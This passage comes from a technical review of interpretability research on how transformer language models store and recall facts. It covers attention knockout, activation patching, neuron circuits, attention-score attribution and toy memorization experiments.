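However, a knockout not only removes the blocked token's information but also increases the attention weights on the other tokens, because the weights still have to sum to 1. In the worked example, A, B and the sink had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the pre-activation was 0.6. Deleting A's contribution and leaving the other weights unchanged would lower the pre-activation to −0.6. Blocking attention to A instead raises B's weight to 0.75 and lowers the pre-activation to −1.05. The extra drop of 0.45 comes entirely from B,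 whose contribution is negative.

Attention knockout is also coarse, since it blocks every head in several layers. It shows that important information moves directly from the subject to the last position, but not what that information is or which head moves it.

### Splitting a head's output by source token

Direct logit attribution measures what a single head contributes to the answer. A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the final normalized residual stream with an output vector for that token. Since the residual stream is a sum, each head's output adds its own amount to every logit. Chughtai and colleagues divided this amount further, by source token. For head h, source position i and answer token t, it is

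aₕᵢ · (uₜ · vₕᵢ) / s

where aₕᵢ is the attention weight, vₕᵢ is the vector that the head copies from position i, uₜ is the output vector of t, and s is the scale of the final LayerNorm. This has the same form as one term of the pre-activation formula. The output vector for "basketball", for instance, takes the place of the neuron's input weights.

They applied this to Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters. For each relation, they added up each head's contribution to the right answer from the subject's tokens, did the same for the relation's tokens, and averaged both sums over prompts. They called a head a subject head if the subject's sum was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. This definition doesn't use attention patterns, but the patterns agreed well with it. Mixed heads are the best argument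 for splitting contributions by source token, because they contribute to the answer from both the subject and the relation, and a single total for each head would hide this.

The method's main weakness here is that it measures only direct effects on the logits. If a head activates a neuron that then writes the answer, the head may score near zero even though the answer depends on it. Google DeepMind found, in work described later, that the neurons that look up an athlete's sport are in early MLP layers, so this method can easily miss the heads that feed them.

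The source position can also be misleading, because by the middle layers the vector at a relation token may already include subject information that earlier heads copied there. Chughtai and colleagues saw signs of this in mixed heads. They consider the split reasonable for short prompts but potentially misleading in longer texts, where the model has more places to store intermediate information.

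### Activation patching

To find components that matter indirectly, researchers use activation patching. It requires three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

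If the third run produces "Paris", the component carries information that is enough to change the answer in this context. With LD for the logit difference, the usual score is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean result, and 0 means it had no effect. The patched component can be an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

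The results depend heavily on how one corrupts the prompt. In earlier work on factual recall, researchers added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and concluded that the early-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL are especially important at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test with noise and with swapped subjects, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of 48, and swapping subjects produced a much weaker one. When they varied the number of layers restored at once, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

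Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything it normally processes. As evidence, they describe a first-layer head in GPT-2 small that normally attends from the second mention of a name to the first. With noise on the second mention, the head largely stopped doing so, and some measures then wrongly counted it as harmful. Noise can therefore change a neuron's input by altering both the vectors that attention copies and the attention weights. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens instead, although they don't dismiss the results obtained with noise. They also prefer the logit difference to the probability, because the probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

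### Whether single neurons are useful units

Patching GPT-2 XL's neurons one at a time would take about 307,000 runs per prompt and position. Researchers instead estimate the effects of all neurons at once from gradients, which measure how much the answer's logit would change if each activation changed slightly. These estimates are helpful only if a manageable number of neurons accounts for most of the effect on the logit.

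Many researchers doubted this because a single neuron often activates on seemingly unrelated texts. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's vectors as sums of learned "features", only a few of which are active at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons of neurons with features were flawed because they used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. The paper instead uses the neurons' activations, before the layer multiplies them by the output weights.

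They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences whose next word must agree with a singular or plural subject, such as "The parents" followed by "are". They ranked the neurons, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original logit difference that remains, after subtracting the difference that remains when every neuron is set to its average. Its completeness is the share that remains when they remove the circuit and keep everything else, so a good circuit scores near 1 on faithfulness and near 0 on completeness.

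Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of computing the gradients reduced them further, and about 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect scores on both measures. These neurons are only the MLP part of the circuit, because the tests left the attention layers in place.

Besides subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues studied factual recall with 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. Using automatically generated descriptions, they picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital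 of another state. Changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions. Selecting neurons by hand is a weakness of the method, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire traced which upstream neurons drive a given neuron and which downstream neurons use its output. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs per layer. They grouped the subcircuits they found into "modes", each corresponding to one function of the neuron. Most neurons had either a single mode or one far more important than the rest.

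Weak activations mattered little, since setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Strong activations could often be predicted from a short description of the neuron. Given this description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out.

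*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B writes the name "John" when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, but also when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. Researchers therefore need to find out what activates a neuron as well as what it writes.

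This recent evidence comes from fairly large models and may not carry over to the small ones in the cases below. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a 2023 study in which the median neuron in a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. The essay presents this as part of a working hypothesis.

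### Connecting a neuron to heads and source tokens

Once a neuron looks important, the researcher can use the pre-activation formula to find which heads and tokens feed it. They run the model on the prompt and record the attention weights and the LayerNorm scale. Each term aₕᵢ · cₕᵢ / s is the amount that head h contributed from position i. Beyond the first layer, they have to compute the token contributions from the actual vectors at the source positions, and they can divide these contributions further into the parts that earlier neurons wrote.

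This calculation holds the attention pattern and the normalization scale fixed, which makes the neuron's pre-activation a sum of separate contributions that add up exactly, apart from the bias. Arora and colleagues also fixed the attention weights and normalization scale, along with the nonlinear factor in each neuron, and used gradients to calculate how strongly one neuron affects another. Counting only direct connections worked better than also including routes through other neurons. About 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons preserved more than 80% of the logit difference in the agreement task.

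Doing this on real prompts matters because a large entry in a lookup table doesn't show that the model uses it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses this problem for a one-layer transformer. A model has to pass many signals through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so parts that never interact on real text can still have strong connections in the weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same research team had already found many connections between features that never activated together in millions of tokens.

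The fixed pattern doesn't show why the head attended where it did. In the Michael Jordan construction from the previous section, only the first name contributes to the neuron's input, while the surname determines how much attention the first name gets. For "Michael Jordan", the calculation attributes 0.9 to "Michael" and nothing to "Jordan". If we replace "Jordan" with "Duncan" and keep the old pattern, the neuron's input stays at 0.9. In the real model, the surname changes the query, the weight on "Michael" drops to 0.1, and the neuron does not activate. So the attribution is arithmetically correct but misses the neuron's dependence on "Jordan".

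### Explaining why the head attended there

Anthropic's interpretability team ran into the same problem with its own circuit diagrams. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The diagram, made with fixed attention patterns, correctly showed a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it did not show why the model attended to that token.

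Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention scores. Before the softmax, a score depends on the vector at the current position and the vector at the source position, and it is linear in each of them. If sparse autoencoders split both vectors into features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

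scoreᵢ = Σ_f Σ_g q_f · M_fg · k_g(i) + remainder

Here q_f is the activation of feature f at the current position, k_g(i) is the activation of feature g at position i, and M_fg measures how strongly the head's query and key matrices match the two features. The remainder covers biases and whatever the features don't capture. Kamath and colleagues decided which heads to examine by calculating how much each one contributed to a connection in the diagram. A head's contribution is again an attention weight multiplied by how well the copied vector aligns with the target.

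In the "Aunt Sally" text, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only where the heads compute their keys. The model then predicted generic aunt names. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, because other heads started attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

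In another of their examples, which is closer to factual recall, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information from the word "banana" led to the answer, and the features that supplied it didn't clearly explain the difference. Different heads carried the information in each case. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries, the attention of both groups shifted as expected, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". As in the Michael Jordan construction, the query and key weights determined whether the two things belonged together.

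The method explains scores rather than attention weights. The relative weight of two tokens A and B depends only on the difference between their scores, so subtracting B's list of feature pairs from A's explains it, except for the remainder. Explaining the absolute weight of A also requires the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores, but they had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered and had to look through them by hand. They also left open how position affects the choice, for example when a text mentions several aunts. Neuronpedia, a public interpretability website, now offers a similar tool that lists the pairs of query and key features behind an attention edge in the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

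### Testing the connection

By this stage, the researcher has identified an important edge and neuron and calculated how they are linked. To confirm the link, the researcher can block the edge and check whether the neuron's pre-activation changes by about the predicted amount, allowing for the attention that other tokens gain. The researcher can then block the edge again while holding the neuron at its original activation. If this restores the right answer, the edge affects the answer through that neuron. If the answer only partly recovers, some of the effect passes through other paths. The two interventions in the previous section would then show whether the neuron responds to the ratio or the total of the attention weights.

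Each experiment above tests part of this chain. Arora and colleagues changed neurons and observed the answer, but they didn't change the attention that feeds those neurons. Kamath and colleagues, who also observed the answer, did change the attention but worked with features instead of neurons.

A successful intervention is not conclusive either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. For a claim about a head and a neuron, one could run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, or compare the chosen edge with random edges that have similar attention weights.

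### What the same heads do on other text

All these methods identify what a head does on the chosen prompts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool for examining heads on ordinary text and found that heads rarely behave there as a narrow task suggests. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to attend from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. It also attends between the pieces of long words and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

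A head from the middle layers was harder to describe. It was tested on 185 artificial sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in the same country, though one was not. In 98% of cases, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples didn't clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places.

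One of these examples was an edge from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was responding to the information stored at that position, not to the word "a" itself. A researcher could not have learned this from the tokens and the attention pattern alone.

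## Random facts in a one-layer transformer

A language model's weights hold memorized facts mixed in with grammar, arithmetic and much else, so it is hard to isolate how the model stores facts. In July 2026, two interpretability researchers avoided this problem by training very small transformers on only random facts. They also compared models with variable attention weights to models with fixed ones. The Michael Jordan construction showed that variable weights can help a single neuron recognize a pair of names, but it did not show that a trained model would use them this way.

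### The task

Each fact consists of two input tokens and a label, which the model has to predict as the next token. The researchers listed every possible pair of input tokens, shuffled the list and kept as many as they wanted to test. They assigned the labels in turn, so every label had about the same number of pairs. Knowing one fact doesn't help the model predict another, so it has to memorize each one.

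The main experiment used 16 labels and 32 input tokens, which form 1,024 possible pairs. The residual stream had 16 entries and the MLP had 16 neurons, so a model that learned hundreds of facts could not have a separate neuron for each one.

The full model had one attention head, followed by an MLP at the second position, where the model made its prediction. It applied RMSNorm before the attention layer, the MLP and the output. The researchers could remove the MLP, its biases, the residual path around it or the norms. They could also choose between ReLU and GELU neurons.

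### Three ways to combine the tokens

The second position needs information about the first token. The researchers compared three ways of getting it there:

- **Learned attention:** an ordinary head, whose attention weights can depend on both tokens.
- **Uniform attention:** the same head, but each token always gets a weight of one half.
- **Separate embeddings:** no attention at all. The model has one embedding table for the first position and another for the second, and adds the two vectors.

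Call the first token x and the second token y. Leaving out normalization, a neuron's pre-activation with learned attention is

z = o(y) + a(x, y) · c(x) + (1 − a(x, y)) · c(y) + b

Here a is the attention weight on the first token, and the other symbols are defined as before. With uniform attention, a is always ½, which leaves a sum of one number that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. Separate embeddings also give such a sum, so the limit on single neurons from the name-pair argument applies in both cases.

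Learned attention can do everything that uniform attention can. If the query matrix is zero, every score is zero, and the softmax gives each of the two tokens half of the attention. Separate embeddings can also reproduce uniform attention, because the two tables can store each token's contribution to the head's output. They are more flexible, since uniform attention computes both tokens' contributions from one shared embedding table.

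Only two tokens are visible, so the experiment tests whether attention weights need to vary at all, but not whether their ratio or size matters.

### How the researchers counted learnable facts

The researchers used a binary search to find the largest set of facts each version of the model could learn perfectly, meaning that the right label had the highest logit for every fact. For example, if a model can learn 512 facts, the next test uses 768, and if it can't, the next test uses 256. Halving the remaining range each time finds the limit among 1,024 possibilities in about ten tests. Each longer list of facts contained the shorter ones, so any weights that stored the longer list would also store the shorter ones.

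Training can fail because of unlucky starting weights, so for each test the researchers trained 11 models on the same facts from different random starting weights. They searched separately for the largest set of facts that at least one model learned, that most models learned, and that all 11 learned. They repeated every search four times.

The results below require only one success in 11 because this criterion gave the most consistent limits. Each limit is the largest set for which training found working weights, so the architecture might be able to store more.

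### Which parts of the model mattered

The MLP had the largest effect on how many facts a model learned. Models with neither an MLP nor norms learned about 208 facts, regardless of how they combined the tokens. Each row of the table compares models that differ in one way, and the ranges cover the different settings of everything else.

| Change | Additional facts learned | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
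| Adding the MLP | 324 to 794 | 60% to 373% |
| Adding norms to a model without an MLP | 162 to 362 | 79% to 174% |
| Adding norms to a model with an MLP | 22 to 240 | 2% to 42% |
| Uniform instead of learned attention | 46 to 222 | 8% to 39% |
| Separate embeddings instead of uniform attention | 74 to 176 | 8% to 24% |
| Adding the residual path around the MLP | −8 to 244 | −1% to 34% |
| Adding biases to the MLP | −52 to 156 | −5% to 22% |
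| GELU instead of ReLU | −6 to 78 | 0% to 13% |

The two rows on combining tokens leave out the models with neither an MLP nor norms, where all three methods did equally well. The table also excludes one unusual combination, discussed below. Some models learned all 1,024 facts, so the table may understate the largest gains.

Uniform attention thus beat learned attention, and no attention was better still. The researchers then compared the full model, with learned attention, to a model with only separate embeddings, ReLU neurons and an output layer, at a range of sizes. Both learned similar numbers of facts, which grew roughly with the square of the model dimension, much as the number of weights does.

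A model doesn't need attention weights that vary with the tokens for this task. The first token's information has to reach the second position, where the neurons can separate the facts. The researchers suspect that learned attention in their models also did little more than add the two tokens' information together, but they infer this from how many facts the models learned, not from the attention patterns. The task is also simple for attention to handle, because the two relevant tokens are always in the same places and there is nothing else to attend to.

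### Why learned attention did worse

Learned attention can reproduce uniform attention exactly, so a lack of expressiveness can't explain why it did worse. The researchers conclude that it is harder to train. Its results also varied the most between repeated searches, and its limits fell the most when more of the 11 models had to succeed.

Training problems can greatly reduce the number of facts a model learns. Models with an MLP, norms and ReLU neurons, but no biases and no residual path around the MLP, learned almost as few facts as models without an MLP. The researchers couldn't explain this. A reader then reran their code on the version without attention and found that these models could store many more facts than they had learned in training.

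Apart from its gains, RMSNorm only rescales a vector. Without biases or a residual path, the rescaling passes straight through the ReLU and the linear layers, so it can change the size of the logits but not which one is highest. Weights trained without norms should therefore still work with the norms on. The reader tried this with a model that had learned 672 facts, and it still got all of them right. Training with the norms on had reached only 504 facts.

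The likely cause is that all the neurons can become silent for some fact. The MLP then outputs zero, all the labels tie, and the gradient for that fact is zero, so training on it can't correct the error. Adding a bias to the MLP's output raised the limit to 1,024. This explanation is incomplete, because removing the norms also raised the limit, to 832, even though silent neurons should cause the same problem without them. The test doesn't involve attention, but it shows that a model in this experiment can have much more capacity than its measured limit suggests.

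### Attention that stores facts without an MLP

Attention can also separate the facts by itself. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, trained models with a single attention layer, no MLP and no normalization on random labels for all 2,500 pairs of 50 tokens. If the attention weights were fixed, every logit would be the sum of a number for the first token and a number for the second. The difference between two labels' logits would also be such a sum, so the model would have the same trouble with name pairs as a single neuron. The attention weights have to depend on the pair to avoid this problem.

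Accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads and quadratically with the dimension of each head. More heads and larger heads both let the layer copy more information, but adding heads gave only linear growth, so Dana and colleagues attribute the faster growth from larger heads to their ability to form more complex attention patterns. They also proved a minimum number of facts that the layer can memorize, which is 210 for 20 heads when the heads and embedding both have dimension 10. Accuracy in the trained models grew considerably faster than this minimum.

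These models memorized more than models with one head, an MLP and the same number of parameters. This seems to contradict the 2026 experiment, in which the MLP mattered most. Dana and colleagues attribute their result to MLPs being harder to train, and they expect MLPs to store more when training is not the limiting factor. In the 2026 experiment, attention seemed hard to train, so both comparisons depend on how well the training worked. Dana and colleagues measured average accuracy over all pairs and used many heads, whereas the 2026 experiment required a perfect score and used one head. With one head and no MLP or norms, learned attention in that experiment did no better than uniform attention.

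It is hard to see how an attention layer stores such facts. In a related project, a researcher visualized an attention-only model with five tokens and three heads. The boundaries between labels were intricate, mainly because of the attention patterns. In general, the researcher did not find that each head memorized its own share of the facts. Training the heads one after another, which would encourage such a division, worked less well than training them together.

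### Larger models with random attention

Learned attention plays a bigger role in two studies of larger models. Both use a task from *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024). The input is a pair of integers from 1 to 512 and the label is a random integer from the same range, so there are 262,144 facts, each containing 9 bits. A fully trained two-layer transformer memorized 80% of them, or about 2.9 bits per parameter. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings and the output layer, leaving the attention and MLP weights at their random starting values, the model memorized 5%.

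In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) used the same task to test which parts need training. In one version, they froze only the query and key matrices, so the attention pattern still depended on the tokens but training couldn't adjust it directly. In another, they replaced the attention pattern with a fixed random matrix that ignored the tokens. In a third, they froze the MLP.

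| Two-layer model | Facts memorized | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen query and key matrices | 69% | 2.25 |
| Fixed random mixing | 67% | 2.18 |
| Frozen MLP | 19% | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLP did by far the most damage, which agrees with the one-layer results. Letting the attention pattern depend on the tokens made almost no difference when the query and key matrices were random. Training those matrices added about 66,000 trainable parameters, and the model stored about 730,000 more bits, or roughly 11 bits per added parameter. The full model stores about 3 bits per parameter on average, so the added parameters must also have helped the rest of the model store more. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and the MLP work together on memorization.

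Learned attention isn't always needed to memorize, since both versions with random attention also reached 100% in larger models. It seems to help when a model has little spare capacity, but it did not help the one-layer models, which were also tested at their limits. The larger models had two layers and four heads, and learned attention was compared with random attention instead of uniform attention. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

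### Storing facts in silent neurons

If the neurons can separate the facts without help from attention, it should be possible to write down weights that do this. The two researchers who ran the one-layer experiment tried to set such weights with a fixed recipe instead of training. They used the version with separate embeddings, ReLU neurons and an output layer. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so they could directly specify what each token adds to each neuron and what each neuron adds to each logit.

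Their recipe assigns each label a set of neurons, and the sets overlap. All of a label's neurons must be silent on every fact with that label. Each neuron has an output weight of −2 to its own labels and 0 to the others. The right label therefore always gets a logit of zero, while a wrong label gets a negative logit if at least one of its neurons is active. The model makes a mistake only when all the neurons of some wrong label are also silent.

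Silent neurons are convenient because they all have the same output. Active neurons can have different outputs, so a few strong activations for a wrong label could outweigh many weaker ones for the right label.

The basketball example shows why a label needs more than one neuron. Suppose "Michael" and "Duncan" each add −1 to the first neuron, while "Tim" and "Jordan" each add 1. The second neuron has the opposite weights.

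| Name | First neuron | Second neuron | Logit of "basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 | 2 | −4 |

Each neuron rules out one of the mixed names but not the other. Together they separate all four cases, with no change in attention.

With hundreds of random facts, the researchers choose the weights for each neuron as follows:

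1. List all the facts whose labels use this neuron.
2. Give a weight of −1 to the most frequent first tokens in the list, and do the same for the second tokens.
3. If neither token of a listed fact has received −1, give both of them 0.
4. Give all the remaining tokens 1.

For example, take a vocabulary of A, B, C and D, and let the listed facts be AB, AC, BD, CD and DA. A is the most frequent first token and D the most frequent second token, so both get −1. This covers every fact except DA, so D in first position and A in second position get 0. The pre-activations are then:

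| First token | A second (0) | B second (1) | C second (1) | D second (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (−1)** | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **B (1)** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **C (1)** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **D (0)** | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The neuron is inactive on all five listed facts, as required, but also on AA, AD and DD. If AD has a different label, this neuron fails to rule out its own labels there, and other neurons have to do it. Assigning more neurons to each label makes it more likely that they will. However, each neuron is then assigned to more labels and has to be inactive on more facts, so it rules out less. The researchers searched for the best number of neurons per label at each model size.

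At 90% accuracy, trained models stored about 9.7 times as many facts as the hand-coded models, although the number grew with size at nearly the same rate for both. At 100% accuracy, the gap was wider and increased with size. Hybrid models, which kept the hand-coded input weights and trained only the output weights, stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than fully trained models at either level of accuracy. Better output weights would therefore close much of the gap, but the hand-coded input weights must also be worse than those that training finds. Models with random input weights and a trained output layer stored far fewer facts than the hybrids, so the hand-coded input weights are still much better than random ones.

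### Storing facts in the strength of one neuron

The researchers also give a construction that can store every possible fact, provided that the model has at least one more neuron than it has input tokens. Suppose the tokens are A, B and C, the labels are 1, 2 and 3, and the facts are:

| First token | A second | B second | C second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **B** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

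Three of the four neurons are selectors, one for each possible first token. The first token adds 0 to its own selector and −10 to the other two. The second token adds to each selector the correct label from that selector's row of the table. For example, if the second token is C, it adds 3 to A's selector, 1 to B's and 2 to C's.

For the pair BC, the selectors for A, B and C therefore have pre-activations of −7, 1 and −8. Only B's selector is active, and its activation of 1 is the correct label.

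The output layer still has to turn this activation into a choice of label. The fourth neuron always has an activation of 1. Label k gets an output weight of 2k from each selector and −k² from the fourth neuron, so if the active selector has activation v, the label's logit is

2kv − k² = v² − (v − k)²

This is highest when k equals v. In the example, v is 1, and the three labels get logits of 1, 0 and −3.

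Whether a selector is active depends only on the first token, and the strength of its activation stores the fact. Recording which neurons are on or off would therefore reveal the first token but not the label. The researchers doubt that trained models work like this, because the construction activates only two neurons for any fact. It also needs more than the 16 neurons that the models in their main experiment had for 32 input tokens.

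### What the trained neurons do

Trained models don't seem to use the silent-neuron recipe either. Their activations suggest that they store facts in patterns of active neurons, with the proportions of active and silent neurons roughly the reverse of those in the recipe.

The input weights also differ. The recipe uses only −1, 0 and 1. A model trained on as many facts as the hand-coded model could store had input weights in a narrow cluster around zero and a broader cluster on either side. In a model trained on as many facts as it could learn, the weights were spread much more evenly, and it was no longer clear that there were three clusters.

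An example in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) shows how active neurons can combine to store random facts. The task is similar, but every label is either 0 or 1. The model again adds two token vectors and passes the sum to an MLP. With three possible tokens in each position, the facts form a table of nine entries, which two neurons can reproduce:

| First token | Labels | First neuron | Second neuron |
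|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The three numbers in each cell are for A, B and C as the second token. Each neuron has a set of tokens for each position and is active when both tokens are in their sets. The first neuron is active when each token is A or C, and the second is active when the first token is A or B and the second token is B. Each label is the sum of the two activations.

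The trained models in that project were messier. They used fractional values, subtracted some neurons from others and spread the facts across every neuron. They also stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with 1.58 for the best construction the author could find, so adding up simple blocks doesn't fully explain how they work.

Capacity may no longer be the main obstacle for hand-coded solutions. Soon after publishing the one-layer experiment, one of the two researchers reported that AI agents had found hand-coded weights that store about as many facts as trained models, and sometimes slightly more. But different weights can store the same number of facts, so matching a trained model's capacity doesn't show how that model stores its facts. The researchers have therefore asked the agents to look for solutions whose weights and activations also resemble those of trained models.

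## Recalling a fact from a subject and a relation

In the experiments on random facts, attention could reach only two tokens, both informative and in fixed positions. It could give each half the weight and leave the rest to the MLP. Real prompts also contain many tokens unrelated to the fact. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) added such tokens to a synthetic task in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, so that attention has to find the informative ones first.

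### A subject and a relation among noise tokens

Each fact in the task links a subject token and a relation token to an answer token, such as "France" and "capital" to "Paris". Every relation has its own set of answers, so no token can be both a capital and a currency. A prompt contains the subject and the relation at random positions among random noise tokens. It ends with an end-of-sequence token, where the model has to output the answer.

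The model has one attention layer with several heads, followed by an MLP. The MLP receives only the attention output, so the own-token term in the pre-activation formula is zero. The model has no normalization, so the scale in the formula is 1.

The experiments used prompts of 32 tokens. Uniform attention would give the subject and relation together about 6% of the weight and the 29 noise tokens about 91%. In the theoretical model, all tokens have random embeddings of the same length, so the sum of the noise vectors would typically be almost four times as long as the sum of the two informative vectors, and the MLP would receive mostly noise.

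Nichani and colleagues solve this by giving each head a list of subjects or relations to attend to. The query always comes from the end-of-sequence token, so it is the same for every prompt. The attention score is about β for a token on the head's list, β/2 for the end-of-sequence token and 0 for anything else, where β is a large number. If a listed token is present, the head puts almost all its attention on it. Otherwise the head attends to the end-of-sequence token, which works well as a sink because the head copies nothing from it.

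With β = 10 and 32 tokens, a head that finds its token gives it 99% of the attention. A head that finds no match gives the sink only 83%, because the sink's score is closer to the scores of the noise tokens. β must therefore be larger to keep unused heads inactive than to find the right token.

### Storing the facts in attention or in the MLP

Once attention has found the two tokens, the model can store the facts in either the attention layer or the MLP. Let N be the number of subjects and R the number of relations, so there are N × R facts. Let D be the largest number of different answers for any relation. The residual stream has d entries, the attention layer has H heads of dimension h, and the MLP has W neurons. The attention layer has 4dHh parameters and the MLP has 2dW.

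Nichani and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the random embeddings, there are weights that give perfect accuracy if either of these sets of conditions holds. The symbol ≳ means "at least, up to constants and powers of logarithms".

| Where the facts are | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Attention layer, no MLP | d ≳ max(R, D) and Hh ≳ N + R |
| MLP | dW ≳ NR, Hh ≳ N + R and W ≳ C |

C is the largest number of facts that share an answer. The condition on Hh appears in both rows because the heads must recognize every subject and relation, wherever the facts are stored. In the second row, the number of MLP parameters must grow almost in proportion to the number of facts. The same is true of the attention parameters in the first row if D ≤ R ≤ N. A separate counting argument shows that any model needs at least about NR log D bits, so neither method uses much more space than necessary.

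In the attention version, the head that attends to "France" raises the logits of all answers about France by about 1. The head that attends to "capital" does the same for all capitals, so the logit for "Paris" rises by about 2, while those for "euro" and "Tokyo" rise by about 1 each. The subject heads and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues identified in Pythia-2.8b combine in a similar way.

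This method only adds a number for the subject to a number for the relation, the same kind of sum that failed on the basketball players' names. It works here because no two relations share an answer. It would fail if, for example, Ann was born in Rome and works in Paris, while Bob was born in Paris and works in Rome.

In the MLP version, the heads copy the subject and relation vectors into separate parts of the residual stream, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. This version resembles the model with separate embeddings in the previous section, except that attention has to remove the noise first. The proof uses neurons with polynomial activations instead of ReLUs.

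Nichani and colleagues trained models of many different shapes and found that, as predicted, the largest set of facts a model could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew linearly with its total number of parameters. On a fixed set of 1,024 facts, models with fewer MLP parameters could compensate with more attention parameters, and vice versa, as long as the attention layer was large enough to find the two tokens. The experiments measured accuracy, not attention patterns, so the trained heads may divide up the tokens differently from those in the proof.

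### Learning the relation first

A model learns to use the relation before the subject. Nichani and colleagues analysed a simplified attention layer with no softmax, trained on many more subjects than relations. Early in training, the parameters for attending to relations and using them to predict the answer grow, while those for subjects and noise stay close to zero. At this stage, the model predicts from the relation alone. Asked for the capital of France, it spreads its probability over all the capitals, which the paper describes as a form of hallucination.

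The likely reason is frequency, since with 16 subjects and 4 relations, each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts and each subject in a sixteenth. In an experiment of this size with eight answers per relation, the loss stayed for a while at log 8, the value for a model that gives equal probability to each of the relation's eight answers. It then fell to zero as the model learned the subjects. A single softmax head went through a similar stage.

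### Storing the facts in the subject's embedding

The theorems above assume random embeddings that stay fixed during training. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) let the model learn its embeddings and found that the MLP can then be much smaller.

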